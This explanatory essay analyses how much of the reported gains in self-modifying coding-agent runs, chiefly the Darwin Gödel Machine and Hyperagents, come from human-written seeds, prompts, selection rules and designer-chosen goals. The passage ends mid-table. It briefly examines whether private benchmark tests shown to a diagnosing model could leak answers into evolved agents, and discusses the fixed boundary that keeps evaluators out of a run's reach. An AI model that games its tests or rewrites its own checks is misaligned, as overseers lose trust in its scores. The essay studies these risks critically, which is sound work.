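# Human seeding, curation and intervention in self-modifying agent runs

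## How a self-modifying agent run works and where people enter it

A self-modifying agent run is an experiment in which a program built around a language model repeatedly rewrites its own code, while a test scores each new version. Researchers usually report the result as an increase in the share of test tasks solved, from the first version to the best later one. People write the first version, the test, the rules that determine which versions continue, and often the text that prompts each change. Working out how much of the increase these human contributions explain requires some knowledge of how the run works.

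### The model and the code around it

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word *agent* only for a model working in a loop. The model observes something (a file, an error message), takes an action (runs a command, edits the file) and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. The *scaffold*, which many authors call the harness, is everything around the model that makes the loop possible, including the prompts, the tools, any stored memory and the code that calls the model again. In the runs discussed here, only the scaffold changes. The model is *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same throughout.

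A scaffold is ordinary code in a folder, so a coding agent can edit its own scaffold like any other software. For example, if the agent's editing tool can only overwrite whole files, an agent with access to its own source can rewrite the tool to replace a single string within a file. The next version of the agent then starts with the new tool.

A self-modifying agent changes itself, not only the code it is given to work on. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of change. Fixing a bug in a web framework helps that framework's users, while improving the agent's editing tool changes the agent, which keeps the better tool for its next task. The paper counts a change to the agent as an improvement only if someone shows that it helped in later work, because passing a test on the current task is evidence only that the current patch works.

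### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a loop of this kind for coding agents. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) uses test scores instead of proofs. A run starts from one deliberately simple hand-written agent and lasts 80 iterations, each producing one new agent. An *archive* stores the agents that survive.

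An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. A fixed formula gives each agent a weight, and the program draws parents at random in proportion to those weights:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its working children, meaning those that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. If neither agent has children, one that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, close to the weaker agent's. Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being selected.

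The next step is to diagnose a failure. The paper's main text describes the parent as analysing its own test logs. The appendix specifies that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then proposes one general improvement, written as a software issue. The researchers wrote the prompt for this step. They saw no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose its own failures, but chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models then available.

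The parent receives the issue as a programming task and carries it out by editing a copy of its own codebase, which becomes the child. This step uses Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Testing proceeds in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, a child first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

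Finally, the program adds the child to the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, and otherwise discards it. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents had this ability. A low-scoring child is less likely to become a parent, but it still can. The lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent includes two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. In both cases, a later descendant outscored both parent and child.

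### What the scores measure

SWE-bench consists of real issues from Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the repository and a description of the problem, then writes a patch that must pass hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers filtered to remove unsolvable tasks. Polyglot covers C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, and its tasks mostly ask for a solution written from scratch in a single file. On SWE-bench, the seed agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent the DGM found solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

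The SWE-bench figures come from the subset of tasks that the loop used to score agents. On Polyglot, the researchers also ran the seed agent and the best agent on the full benchmark, most of which the loop had not used. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, a gain of 24 points. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points, so most of the improvement carried over. Part of the difference between the two gains may be chance, since each of the 50 tasks is worth two points and the search keeps the top scorer among many. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, although the loop had never tested it there. The scaffold did get better at coding, but these results don't establish who or what was responsible for the improvement.

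### Hyperagents: an editable improver

The *improver* is the agent that writes the changes. In the DGM it is the coding agent itself, so it changes as the run goes on, but the diagnosis step that tells it what to work on stays as people wrote it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, argues that this arrangement suits coding because an agent that codes better also edits itself better. In other domains, getting better at the task may not help; learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to rewrite its own source code. Their design therefore joins the agent that does the task and the improver (the "meta agent") in one program, and the run may edit all of it, including the procedure for deciding what to change next. In their experiments the improver gained a performance tracker and a store of notes that later iterations consulted.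 Over five runs the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, which they judge comparable to the DGM. The run still cannot change the evaluator, the task data, the model, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The *fixed boundary* separates what the run may rewrite from what only people may change, and Zhang and colleagues accept that every working system has one.

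### Where people act

The loop leaves room for human action at every stage, including after the last iteration.

| When | What people do | How it can affect the reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Write the seed agent and its tools | Sets the starting score and the code that the first changes build on |
| Before the run | Write the prompts that request changes | Points the improver towards some kinds of change |
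| Before the run | Choose the evaluator: tasks, tests and scoring | Defines what counts as a gain |
| Before the run | Set the selection rule and thresholds | Determines which agents receive further attempts |
| During the run | Repair faults and restart | Rescues a run that would have stopped |
| During the run | Change prompts, budgets or other settings | Redirects the search in the light of early results |
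| During the run | Remove agents or lineages | Concentrates the remaining attempts on the others |
| After the run | Pick the agent to report | Favours a score that was partly lucky |
| After the run | Pick the run to report | Can leave failures out of the record |

Readers can find most of the earliest choices in a paper or its code, but not always the experience that led to them. Zhang and colleagues chose the DGM's 40% threshold as a heuristic after seeing how noisy the scores were in preliminary runs, and preliminary testing also guided their choice of Claude for SWE-bench. This is a normal way to design experiments, but it means that a run with no human action after its first iteration can still reflect what people learned from earlier runs.

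Pilot runs also make it harder to distinguish preparing a run from intervening in it. If a run crashes on its tenth iteration, a researcher who patches the code and resumes has intervened. If the researcher instead patches the seed agent and starts again from zero, the second run may be free of interventions, but a reader would want to know about the abandoned one.

Watching a run counts as an intervention only when somebody acts on what they see. The DGM team, for example, monitored scores and code changes and inspected logs by hand.

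### Three meanings of "it improved itself"

The phrase can mean that no human wrote the change. This is the easiest version of the claim to check, because the archive preserves the differences between parent and child, and a reader can see whether the improver produced them. According to its published description, the DGM meets this standard, although the word "itself" slightly overstates this because a second model proposed each change.

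It can also mean that no human steered the run once it had begun. When Zhang and colleagues compare their costs with those of commercial coding agents, they credit the result to "fully autonomous self-improvement without human intervention". Code diffs cannot confirm this claim, because a person could restart a stalled run or delete an unpromising lineage without writing any code, and every surviving change would still be machine-written. Confirming it would require a dated record of what people did.

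The most demanding reading is the counterfactual one, that the gain would have occurred without the human steps. Taken literally, this is false of every run, because no run can happen without a seed agent and an evaluator. The claim is usable only if it specifies a step and an alternative, such as the same run with a vaguer prompt or with one repair withheld. Evidence for it then has to come from comparison runs. The DGM paper includes some that switch off one component at a time, which provide part of an answer. More would be expensive, since a single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

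None of the three claims guarantees the others. Most of the gain in a run that nobody touched may come from a well-written prompt. In a similar case from the Hyperagents experiments, the original DGM did poorly at predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and much better after the researchers rewrote its fixed instructions for that domain. Conversely, a person could fix a typing error that the improver would have fixed one iteration later. A human would then have written a change that the gain didn't depend on.

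A single label on a scale of autonomy can hide these differences. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, defines one such scale, with five levels modeled on those for self-driving cars. At L1, people make every change. At L2, the system suggests changes, and people validate and apply them. At L3, the system proposes, applies and validates changes itself, but people keep the improvement mechanism fixed. At L4, it can also rewrite that mechanism within a limited domain, and at L5 it can do so without that limit.

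*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* places both the DGM and Hyperagents at L4, but Zhang and colleagues designed Hyperagents because the DGM's instruction step was fixed, which is a mark of L3. Both descriptions have a basis in the code, because an improvement mechanism has several parts, which the survey divides into diagnosing, proposing, evaluating and integrating changes. A DGM run can alter the agent that writes each change but not the diagnosis prompt, the evaluator or the archive rules. A Hyperagents run can also alter diagnosis, a difference the shared grade does not show, but it cannot alter evaluation.

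The levels are most relevant to the claim about authorship, since they depend largely on who proposes, applies and validates a change. But they describe a system's design, not how much people steered a particular run. Two runs of the same L4 code would receive the same grade even if nobody touched one and a researcher restarted the other five times. The grade can also suggest the wrong answer on the counterfactual claim. An L2 system whose human reviewer approves every suggestion unchanged is two levels below the DGM, even though its gain would have been the same without the reviewer.

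## Judging the starting agent and its tools

A seed agent affects the reported gain in two ways. People put knowledge into its code and tools, and every later agent in the run inherits that knowledge. The seed's score is also the baseline that researchers subtract from the best later score. These effects can oppose each other, because a well-equipped seed gives the run more to build on but leaves less room for improvement. A badly equipped seed can produce a large gain from repairs that any engineer would have made at the start.

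### Two hand-written editors

The DGM's seed agent has two tools, and Zhang and colleagues print the descriptions from which the model learns to use them. One is a shell for running command-line programs, and the other is a file editor with three commands: `view` displays a whole file, `create` makes a new one, and `edit` overwrites an existing file with new text. According to the editor's description, "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." To change one line of a 2,000-line file with this editor, the agent has to rewrite the other 1,999 lines too, and may damage any of them.

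The run removed this limitation. The paper's appendix prints six patches that lead from the seed to the best SWE-bench agent. The second lets the agent view a chosen range of lines. The third replaces the overwriting command with one that swaps a single string for another, and makes no edit if the old string is missing or occurs more than once. Zhang and colleagues present both changes as improvements that the DGM found automatically.

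The seed in the later Hyperagents experiments could do both from the start. Zhang and colleagues gave it an editor that can show a range of lines, replace a string, insert text after a given line and undo the last edit. A Hyperagents run cannot discover finer editing, because people had already written it into the seed. It is misleading to compare what two runs "invented" without first comparing their seeds.

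### Whether the tools were new

When the DGM run began, the seed could already display a range of lines and replace strings through its shell, though less conveniently. In their description of the shell, the researchers recommend the Unix program `sed` for displaying lines, and `sed` can also replace strings.

Anthropic also released a dedicated text-editing tool of this kind in October 2024, alongside Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model that powered the DGM's SWE-bench run. The tool's commands and arguments include `str_replace`, `old_str`, `new_str` and `view_range`. The editor at the end of the DGM's lineage uses all four names, as does the hand-written Hyperagents editor. The model may well have been rebuilding an interface it had learned in training, although the patches alone cannot establish that.

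The change still has some value, because Zhang and colleagues found that different attempts at finer-grained editing performed very differently, so the run had to produce a version that worked and keep it. But the result is much weaker evidence that the loop can come up with an unknown tool than that it can restore a known one that people left out.

### Code that the seed held but did not use

A list of tools can understate what people supplied. The fifth of the six patches has the agent write up to three candidate solutions, test each one and choose the best. None of the six patches adds the functions the agent calls to find and run a project's regression tests (which check that existing behaviour still works), score the test report and break ties between candidates.

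The first patch shows that the scoring and tie-breaking functions were in the code before the run changed anything. A patch marks added lines with a plus and removed lines with a minus, and the line that imports these functions is unmarked, so it was already there. The seed's main routine made a single attempt at each task and did not use them.

The run connected these existing parts to the main routine, which is a real improvement but a smaller one than inventing the procedure. The paper accurately describes the seed as having two tools, since the model could call only those two, but a reader relying on that description alone would credit the run with code that was already in the seed.

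### What a weak seed does to the baseline

The DGM's seed agent fell well short of what was already possible. On the 200 SWE-bench tasks that the DGM used, the seed solved a fifth. With the same version of Claude, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent built by people, solved 51.0%, slightly more than the DGM's best evolved agent. Most of the DGM's 30-point gain therefore reproduced performance that human engineers had already achieved.

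That is still a considerable feat of automation, and that description does not fit every result. On Polyglot, the seed scored below Aider, a coding agent whose developers had tested it on that benchmark for over a year, and the evolved agent scored well above Aider.

The baseline problem is more severe in the Hyperagents experiment on paper review, which involves predicting conference decisions. The seed scored 0.0. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure because the seed did not return answers in the required format, and they add that part of the early improvement came from learning that format. The seed's score therefore does not measure how well the underlying model can judge papers.

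The printed patches show that this repair was small. The seed's prompt gave the model the task input and asked for a response, without specifying which responses were allowed. A later patch added an instruction to respond with exactly "accept" or "reject".

The best agents reached a median of 0.710, 71 points above the published baseline. A more natural baseline for a task with two answers is about 0.50, the score expected of a seed that knew only the format. In one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Measured from 0.50, the gain would be about 21 points, and less if the repaired seed did better than guess. A hand-written reviewer from an earlier automated research system, AI-Scientist-v2, scored 0.630, 8 points below the best agents' median. The 95% confidence interval around that median, 0.590 to 0.750, includes the reviewer's score.

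The same failure affects the comparisons between methods. Three of the alternatives that Zhang and colleagues tested also finished with a median of 0.0 on paper review: the original DGM, a version with a fixed improver and a version without an archive. On a task with two possible answers, a score of 0.0 almost certainly means that the typical run never got the answer format right. The experiment shows that the full method overcomes this failure more reliably, which matters for a system meant to work in unfamiliar domains, but it doesn't show how the methods would have ranked if all had started with a working interface.

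### The same seed with another model

A seed's score depends on both the scaffold and the model inside it. For the DGM, Zhang and colleagues tested the seed and the best evolved agent from each benchmark's run with models that the run had not tested with. The first row for each benchmark is for the run's own model.

| Benchmark | Model | Seed | Evolved agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
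| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

On Polyglot, the gain almost disappears with either version of Claude. A score near one third on the benchmark's 225 tasks has a standard error of roughly three points, so a difference of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. The unmodified seed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) also scored higher than the evolved agent with o3-mini, so changing the model improved the score slightly more than 80 iterations of self-modification did.

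Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench rows support this, but the Polyglot rows support it only weakly. A plausible explanation is that the Polyglot run fixed problems that o3-mini had with this seed but Claude did not.

The SWE-bench rows also show that a seed's score can understate what a model can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the seed, no better than its predecessor, but 59.5% in the evolved agent. Whole-file editing may be part of the reason, because it is a bigger handicap in SWE-bench's existing projects than in Polyglot's short new programs.

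A seed agent's tool list does not predict its baseline score, so running the seed is the only reliable way to learn how strong it is. On the full Polyglot benchmark, with the same models, the Hyperagents seed scored 8.4% and the DGM seed 14.2%, even though the Hyperagents seed has the better editor. The two seeds also differ in other ways, including their prompts and how they handle a task.

### Seeds in other systems

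Other self-modifying systems begin with different amounts of human work. Eric Zelikman and colleagues start their Self-Taught Optimizer (2024) from a short "seed improver", which asks a language model for several new versions of a program and keeps the one that scores best. The system therefore starts with a way to generate candidates and choose among them, which the DGM run had to assemble. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (2025), Shengran Hu and colleagues fill the archive with hand-designed agents before the search begins, so it contains tested human ideas from the start. A fixed improver then writes the new agents.

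Two coding systems have starting agents closer to the DGM's. Maxime Robeyns and colleagues gave their Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) basic file-editing tools. Live-SWE-agent (2025), by Chunqiu Steven Xia and colleagues, starts with little more than a shell and writes more tools while it works on a task. A sparse seed is less of a handicap in coding, since a capable model can do most file operations through the shell.

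*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher baseline. Its method extends the DGM's loop by letting the improver compare several test records before proposing a change. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its Polyglot score rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. Comparing this result with the two earlier Polyglot results shows how much the choice of measure matters when baselines differ.

| System | Start | End | Gain in points | End divided by start | Share of initial failures removed |
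|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | 2.2 | 19% |
| Hyperagents | 8.4% | 26.7% | 18.3 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 50.8% | 93.3% | 42.5 | 1.8 | 86% |

The Mendel Gödel Machine improved least by ratio but most by either of the other measures. Hyperagents has the best ratio because it had the lowest baseline. None of the columns ranks the methods fairly, because the Mendel Gödel Machine used a different model, which may explain its high starting score more than the seed does. Liu and colleagues also ran the evolved scaffold with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it scored 96.9%. That score can be judged a gain only by comparing it with the original seed's score with the same model.

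### Experiments that change the seed

The most direct test is to repeat the loop from different starting agents. In the Hyperagents work, Zhang and colleagues ran it for 200 iterations from three starting agents. The task was to grade solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, and the score was the agent's rate of agreement with human experts.

| Starting agent | Score at the start | Best agent's score | Gain |
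|---|---|---|---|
| Plain seed | 0.0 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| Agents evolved earlier on paper review and robotics | 0.0 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| ProofAutoGrader, a grader written by people, with an evolved improver | 0.670 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

The final scores are within nine points of one another, but the gains differ by a factor of about twenty, so the size of the gain on this task mainly reflects the run's starting score. The two zeros are again failures to return an answer in the required format.

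The last row changed both the improver and the grader, so it does not isolate the effect of either. Its gain is three tasks on a 100-task test set. On the whole grading benchmark the improvement was slightly larger, from 0.561 to 0.601, but the average size of the grading errors hardly changed (0.178 before and 0.175 after). The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant.

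In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues separated the two halves of the seed, the task agent and the improver. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and transferred one half, both or neither to the grading task. They ran each combination five times, for 50 iterations with the improver held fixed. The median gain was 0.0 with neither half, 0.100 with only the task agent, 0.620 with only the improver and 0.630 with both.

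For this kind of run, the improver was by far the more valuable part of the starting agent. With the original improver, three of the five runs gained nothing in 50 iterations, and the best gained 0.13. Every run began from a format failure, so an improver that quickly recognises and fixes such failures will do very well on this test. The experiment does not show how much of the 0.620 came from that first repair and how much from better grading.

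Nobody can test a completely empty seed in these systems, because an agent that cannot edit files cannot produce a child. People have to supply at least that ability before the first iteration.

Liu and colleagues varied the starting point in a simulation instead. They represent an agent as L switches, of which d are in the wrong position. A task depends on k of the switches, and the agent solves it only if all k are right. The chance of solving a randomly chosen task is then

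P = ((L − d) / L)^k

The formula shows why equal amounts of repair need not produce equal gains. If each task needs four switches to be correct, raising the share of correct switches from 50% to 60% lifts the expected score from 6% to 13%, while raising it from 80% to 90% lifts the score from 41% to 66%. In this model, a stronger seed gains more from the same amount of work, as long as faults remain to be fixed. The Hyperagents team expects the opposite near the top of a scale, where each further point is usually harder to gain. Both effects can be real, and both are reasons not to treat a point gained from a weak seed as equal to one gained from a strong seed.

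In the simulation, the Mendel Gödel Machine beat the DGM and a second method from every starting distance that Liu and colleagues tried, provided that comparing records made a successful repair more likely. The result does not establish the advantage claimed for the method, because that condition assumes it. It does suggest that the advantage, if it exists, does not depend on a weak seed.

### The case for a weak seed

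There are good reasons to start with a simple agent. Zhang and colleagues made the DGM seed "intentionally lightweight" so that any self-improvement would be easy to see. Hyperagents adds that a simple seed leaves many possible designs open, whereas an elaborate one could tie the search to its designers' ideas.

A simple seed also makes it easier to tell what the run contributed. If the seed holds little, most features of the final agent must have appeared during the run, and the archive shows when. If the seed is a mature agent, a late improvement may only activate something its developers had built, as happened on a small scale with the DGM's tie-breaking function. Improvements to a weak seed are also easier to measure. On 60 test tasks, each task is worth 1.7 points, so a real improvement of three points to a strong agent would be hard to distinguish from luck.

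A weak seed does not guarantee success either. A DGM run without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent, started from the same seed with the same poor editor and reached only 23.0% on SWE-bench. In the grading experiment, the plain seed led to a grader within six points of ProofAutoGrader, although nobody had written any grading rules into the seed. Starting from a plain seed is the appropriate way to test whether a loop can build a competent agent in a domain for which people have prepared nothing.

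The argument against a weak starting agent is that readers can misread the gain. A published agent with the same model had already scored 51%, so a rise from 20% to 50% is not the progress beyond existing agents that it sounds like. The designers also chose the low start. By leaving out a familiar tool, they create a gap with a known solution, which a model that has learned from public code is well placed to fill. Such a result is little guide to how much the loop would improve an agent that people have already tuned carefully. The one grading run that began from such an agent gained three points.

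Using a weak seed is defensible for showing that a loop works or for comparing loops that share that seed. It is a poor basis for claims about the size of the improvement, unless the paper also reports what a competently equipped seed would have scored.

### How to test a seed

The first step is to rerun the published seed, unchanged, on the full set of tasks used for the final score. This should be done several times, because the model's answers vary, and at least once with a different model. Each run costs little compared with the $22,000 for a full DGM run on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues estimate $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) and $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. At those rates, one pass costs about $1,200 for the 200 SWE-bench tasks and about $19 for all of Polyglot.

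The next step is to list the seed's obvious handicaps and repair them. Tool descriptions are a good place to start because they often include the tool's limitations. Failed answers reveal format problems, and a score far below random guessing nearly always indicates one. The list should also include unused functions in the code. The person making the list should finish it before reading the run's successful patches; otherwise it will include ideas that look obvious only in hindsight. A reasonable limit is to add only tools and practices that were public before the run and to leave the agent's overall procedure alone.

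The repaired seed then divides the gain into two parts:

final score − seed score = (repaired score − seed score) + (final score − repaired score)

The first part is what a competent engineer could have obtained by removing known handicaps, and the second is what the run achieved beyond that point. For paper review, if 0.50 stands in for the repaired score, the 71-point gain divides into 50 and 21 points. The first part exists because people chose that particular seed, but it is not a human contribution to the final agent, because the run produced both parts. The estimate of the whole gain covers how this fits with the effects of prompts, selection and repairs.

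In a narrower version of this test, someone could apply only the DGM's two editor patches to the seed and run it on the 200 SWE-bench tasks. A score near 50% would mean the missing editor explains most of the gain, while a score near 20% would mean the other four patches mattered more or the patches work only in combination.

To show how the search itself depends on its starting point, the loop has to run again from a poorer and a richer seed, more than once from each, with the same model, tasks and number of iterations. Rerunning the seed alone cannot show this. One way to vary the seed is to swap the two published editors, so that the DGM starts with the Hyperagents editor and Hyperagents starts with the DGM's. Polyglot is the cheaper benchmark for this experiment. At the rate above, testing 80 agents on 60 tasks each would cost at most about $400, plus the cost of writing the changes.

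If all the seeds lead to similar final scores, as they roughly did in the grading experiment, the size of the gain reflects the baseline, and the final score is the better figure to report. If the richer seed still leads at the end, the human work in it is still contributing to the result, and the loop could not replace that work within its budget. If the richer seed finishes lower, that would support the argument that elaborate seeds restrict the search. If the poorer seed never improves, the original result depended on some piece of starting knowledge, and restoring the missing pieces one at a time should identify it.

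## Judging the instructions that drive each change

Designers can leave a tool out of the seed and still suggest it in the mutation prompt, the text specifying what kind of change the improver should make. The hint need not appear in any agent's code, so comparing the first and last agents may not reveal it.

A prompt narrows the search by altering how often the model proposes each kind of change. Suppose one proposal in 200 contains a particular useful repair. Over the 80 iterations of a DGM run, the chance of getting that repair at least once is 1 − 0.995^80, or about 33%. If a person adds a sentence to the prompt that raises the rate to one in 20, the chance rises to 98%, even though the model still writes the repair.

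### What the DGM's diagnosing model reads

Zhang and colleagues print the SWE-bench prompt they gave o1, the DGM's diagnosing model. It contains, in order, a summary of how the agent's code is organised, the code itself, the log of the failed attempt, the GitHub issue, the agent's patch, SWE-bench's private tests for that issue and the results of running them. o1 returns a summary of the log, a list of possible improvements, one chosen proposal, a suggestion for implementing it and a description written as a GitHub issue. Only the last two go to the coding agent.

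Much of the opening summary describes the code, including which file holds the main program and which two functions every tool must define. The rest is design advice. The researchers ask for tools that work in any repository, with no hard-coded paths. They advise against a workflow that forces the agent to use a tool because, they say, it already picks the right tools by itself, and they reserve explicit instructions for unusual tools. They forbid `while True` loops, which can leave the agent stuck, and ask o1 to check how helper functions work before relying on them.

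This advice affects what a run appears to discover. An agent caught in an endless loop would probably have failed the editing check and wasted an iteration. The final agent's tools are general partly because people asked for general tools. The summary also mentions the `utils/` folder, which may have made the seed's unused scoring and tie-breaking functions in that folder easier to find.

Zhang and colleagues reprint the DGM's prompt in the Hyperagents paper without the opening summary and the advice it contains. Because a printed prompt can be incomplete, an auditor should work from the text that the code sends to the model.

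### The private tests

The private tests are the most sensitive item in the prompt because they show what a correct solution to the failed task must do. The coding agent never sees them while it works on a benchmark task. But o1 could put part of a solution into its proposal, and the improver could then build it into the child.

Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised particular tests. They also argue that the improvements carried over to other tasks and models, which hard-coded answers would not do. Both points are reasonable, although inspection by hand can miss a subtle hint.

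### Whether the failure shapes the change

A more direct check is to ask whether a child is especially good at the task that prompted its creation. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, ran this check on the DGM's public logs. For each child, the study calculates

d = Y(e) − average of Y over the parent's other failures

Here e is the failed task that o1 read about, and Y is 1 if the child solves a task and 0 otherwise. The DGM picks e at random from the parent's failures. If the choice of failure has no influence on the child, d should average zero, however good or bad the child is overall.

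Across six runs, including comparison runs with parts of the method switched off, 145 changes were suitable for the test. Twelve repaired the failure that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for those failures and 11.6% for the parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test had an 89% chance of detecting an 8-point advantage, so a large effect is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

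These results support the researchers' defence of the private tests. In the main SWE-bench run, none of the 23 eligible children solved the task whose tests o1 had read, against an expected 2.8. Leaked answers would have raised the number that did. But the result does not rule out a broader benefit, because private tests also show what SWE-bench tends to check, and general advice based on them could help equally on every task.

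For the same reason, the result does not show that the failure logs were useless. If most failures share a cause, repairing that cause helps all of them, and d stays near zero. Early in the SWE-bench run, o1 responded to three different failures from two repositories with the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines. The seed's whole-file editor was a handicap on almost any task, so o1 could recognise the problem from almost any log.

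The logs also show that a typical change achieved little. In the main SWE-bench run, a child scored 1.1 points above its parent on average. Of every 58 tasks, it repaired about seven and broke about six. Rong He simulated runs in which changes made no difference on average and selection kept the ones that happened to help. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, close to the 50% that the DGM reached. The simulation uses settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selection could have produced the rise. Even so, a rising score alone is poor evidence that the diagnosis prompt produced well-aimed proposals.

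### When feedback does direct the repair

Feedback had a clearer effect in two controlled studies that Rong He ran with small open models. In the first, Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had failed and the correct answer. The revised instructions corrected its answer to that question 51.9% of the time and its answers to the other failed questions 27.4% of the time. But overall accuracy fell by 19.0 points, because the revisions made many previously correct answers wrong. Many of the revisions had rewritten the line that controlled answer length and format.

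When the starting instructions contained planted wrong rules, the same procedure raised accuracy by 5.4 points. Many failures then had one cause that the model could edit.

The second study kept the target question fixed and varied which failure the model saw. Seeing the target itself, instead of a similar failure, raised Qwen3-4B's repair rate by 20.0 points (8.5 to 31.8). Phi-4-mini's rate rose by 6.7 points, which was not statistically significant. An agent that wrote programs using a small library gained no advantage, because failures of the same type shared a cause.

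A prompt that names the faulty part of a model's instructions can supply most of the repair. In the study, one planted rule made Qwen3-4B round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. When the model could change only the arithmetic instructions, it repaired 65% of the new questions that the rule had spoiled, even though the failure it had seen came from another category. When it could rewrite all its instructions, it repaired 8% with the same feedback.

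These small models differ from the DGM in ways that could explain the contrast. They saw the failure directly, whereas the DGM's coding agent sees only o1's proposal, and they mostly edited written instructions instead of a large program. The analysis of the DGM logs is also limited to one system and one pair of models. Each agent was evaluated only once, and most of the Polyglot children attempted only ten tasks.

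### Goals that people chose

Some instructions come from outside the printed diagnosis prompt. According to Rong He, the SWE-bench code sometimes skips the failed task and assigns a goal written by the designers. If at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended with an empty patch, there is a 25% chance that the goal is "solve empty patches". Otherwise, there is a 25% chance of "solve stochasticity" (variation between attempts). If neither applies and the parent ran out of context (the amount of text the model can handle at once) on a failed task, there is a 25% chance of "solve context length". In all other cases, the program draws a failed task.

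With these probabilities, people chose the goal in at least 25% of iterations, and in 58% when the parent qualified for every goal. Zhang and colleagues omit these goals from the prompts in their appendix, so a reader would overestimate how often the goal came from o1.

All eight working children with the empty-patch goal produced empty patches less often than their parents, and all six with the context goal overran the context less often. But many attempts failed to produce a working child. When every attempt is counted, the intended improvement was 10 percentage points more likely with the empty-patch goal and 3 points more likely with the context goal, and either difference could be due to chance. Changes with a human-chosen goal raised the overall score by 0.34 points on average, compared with 0.33 for changes based on o1's own diagnosis. The goals may have affected the kind of repair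 more than how much it helped.

These instructions may also explain parts of the winning lineage. The first patch on the way to the best SWE-bench agent makes the agent try again, up to three times, if its solution is empty or changes only test files. This closely matches "solve empty patches". The later patch that generates several candidate solutions would fit "solve stochasticity". Both links are inferences from the patches, but anyone can check them against the public logs, which record the goal or task each agent received.

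### A warning about a tool the seed lacked

For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues added a passage about tool schemas, which are structured descriptions of the inputs a tool accepts. They asked o1 to place the words "required" and "type" at the correct level of nesting and to give every property a description. They also forbade unfamiliar arguments, such as `minItems` or `maxItems` in an array called `edit_line_ranges`.

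The printed seed has no `edit_line_ranges` because its editor handles only whole files. The wording suggests that an agent in an earlier trial tried to add line-range editing and wrote a schema that caused an error, and that the researchers then added a warning. The researchers could also have invented the example or taken it from another agent. The repeated proposals for line-range editing in the SWE-bench logs make an earlier attempt plausible but don't prove it.

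The repository's history may contain evidence. The command `git log -S edit_line_ranges` lists the commits that changed how often the name appears. An older prompt without the warning, followed by a commit that adds it and mentions schema errors, would support the inference. A history that begins with the finished prompt would leave the question open, since researchers often publish only the final version of their code. The logs of abandoned trials would then be the best remaining evidence.

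Whatever its origin, the warning also works as a hint, because it puts the name of a line-range editing tool in the prompt o1 receives for every Polyglot failure it diagnoses. If a Polyglot run then adds such a tool, the idea may have come from the prompt.

### Rewriting the instructions for other tasks

The Hyperagents experiments come closest to testing a mutation prompt directly. Zhang and colleagues ran the original DGM on two tasks other than coding, reviewing papers and writing reward functions (the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements while it learns). They then rewrote the DGM's instruction step and ran it again. They ran each method five times, for 100 iterations each time. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

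| Method | Instructions | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | None | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | Written for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
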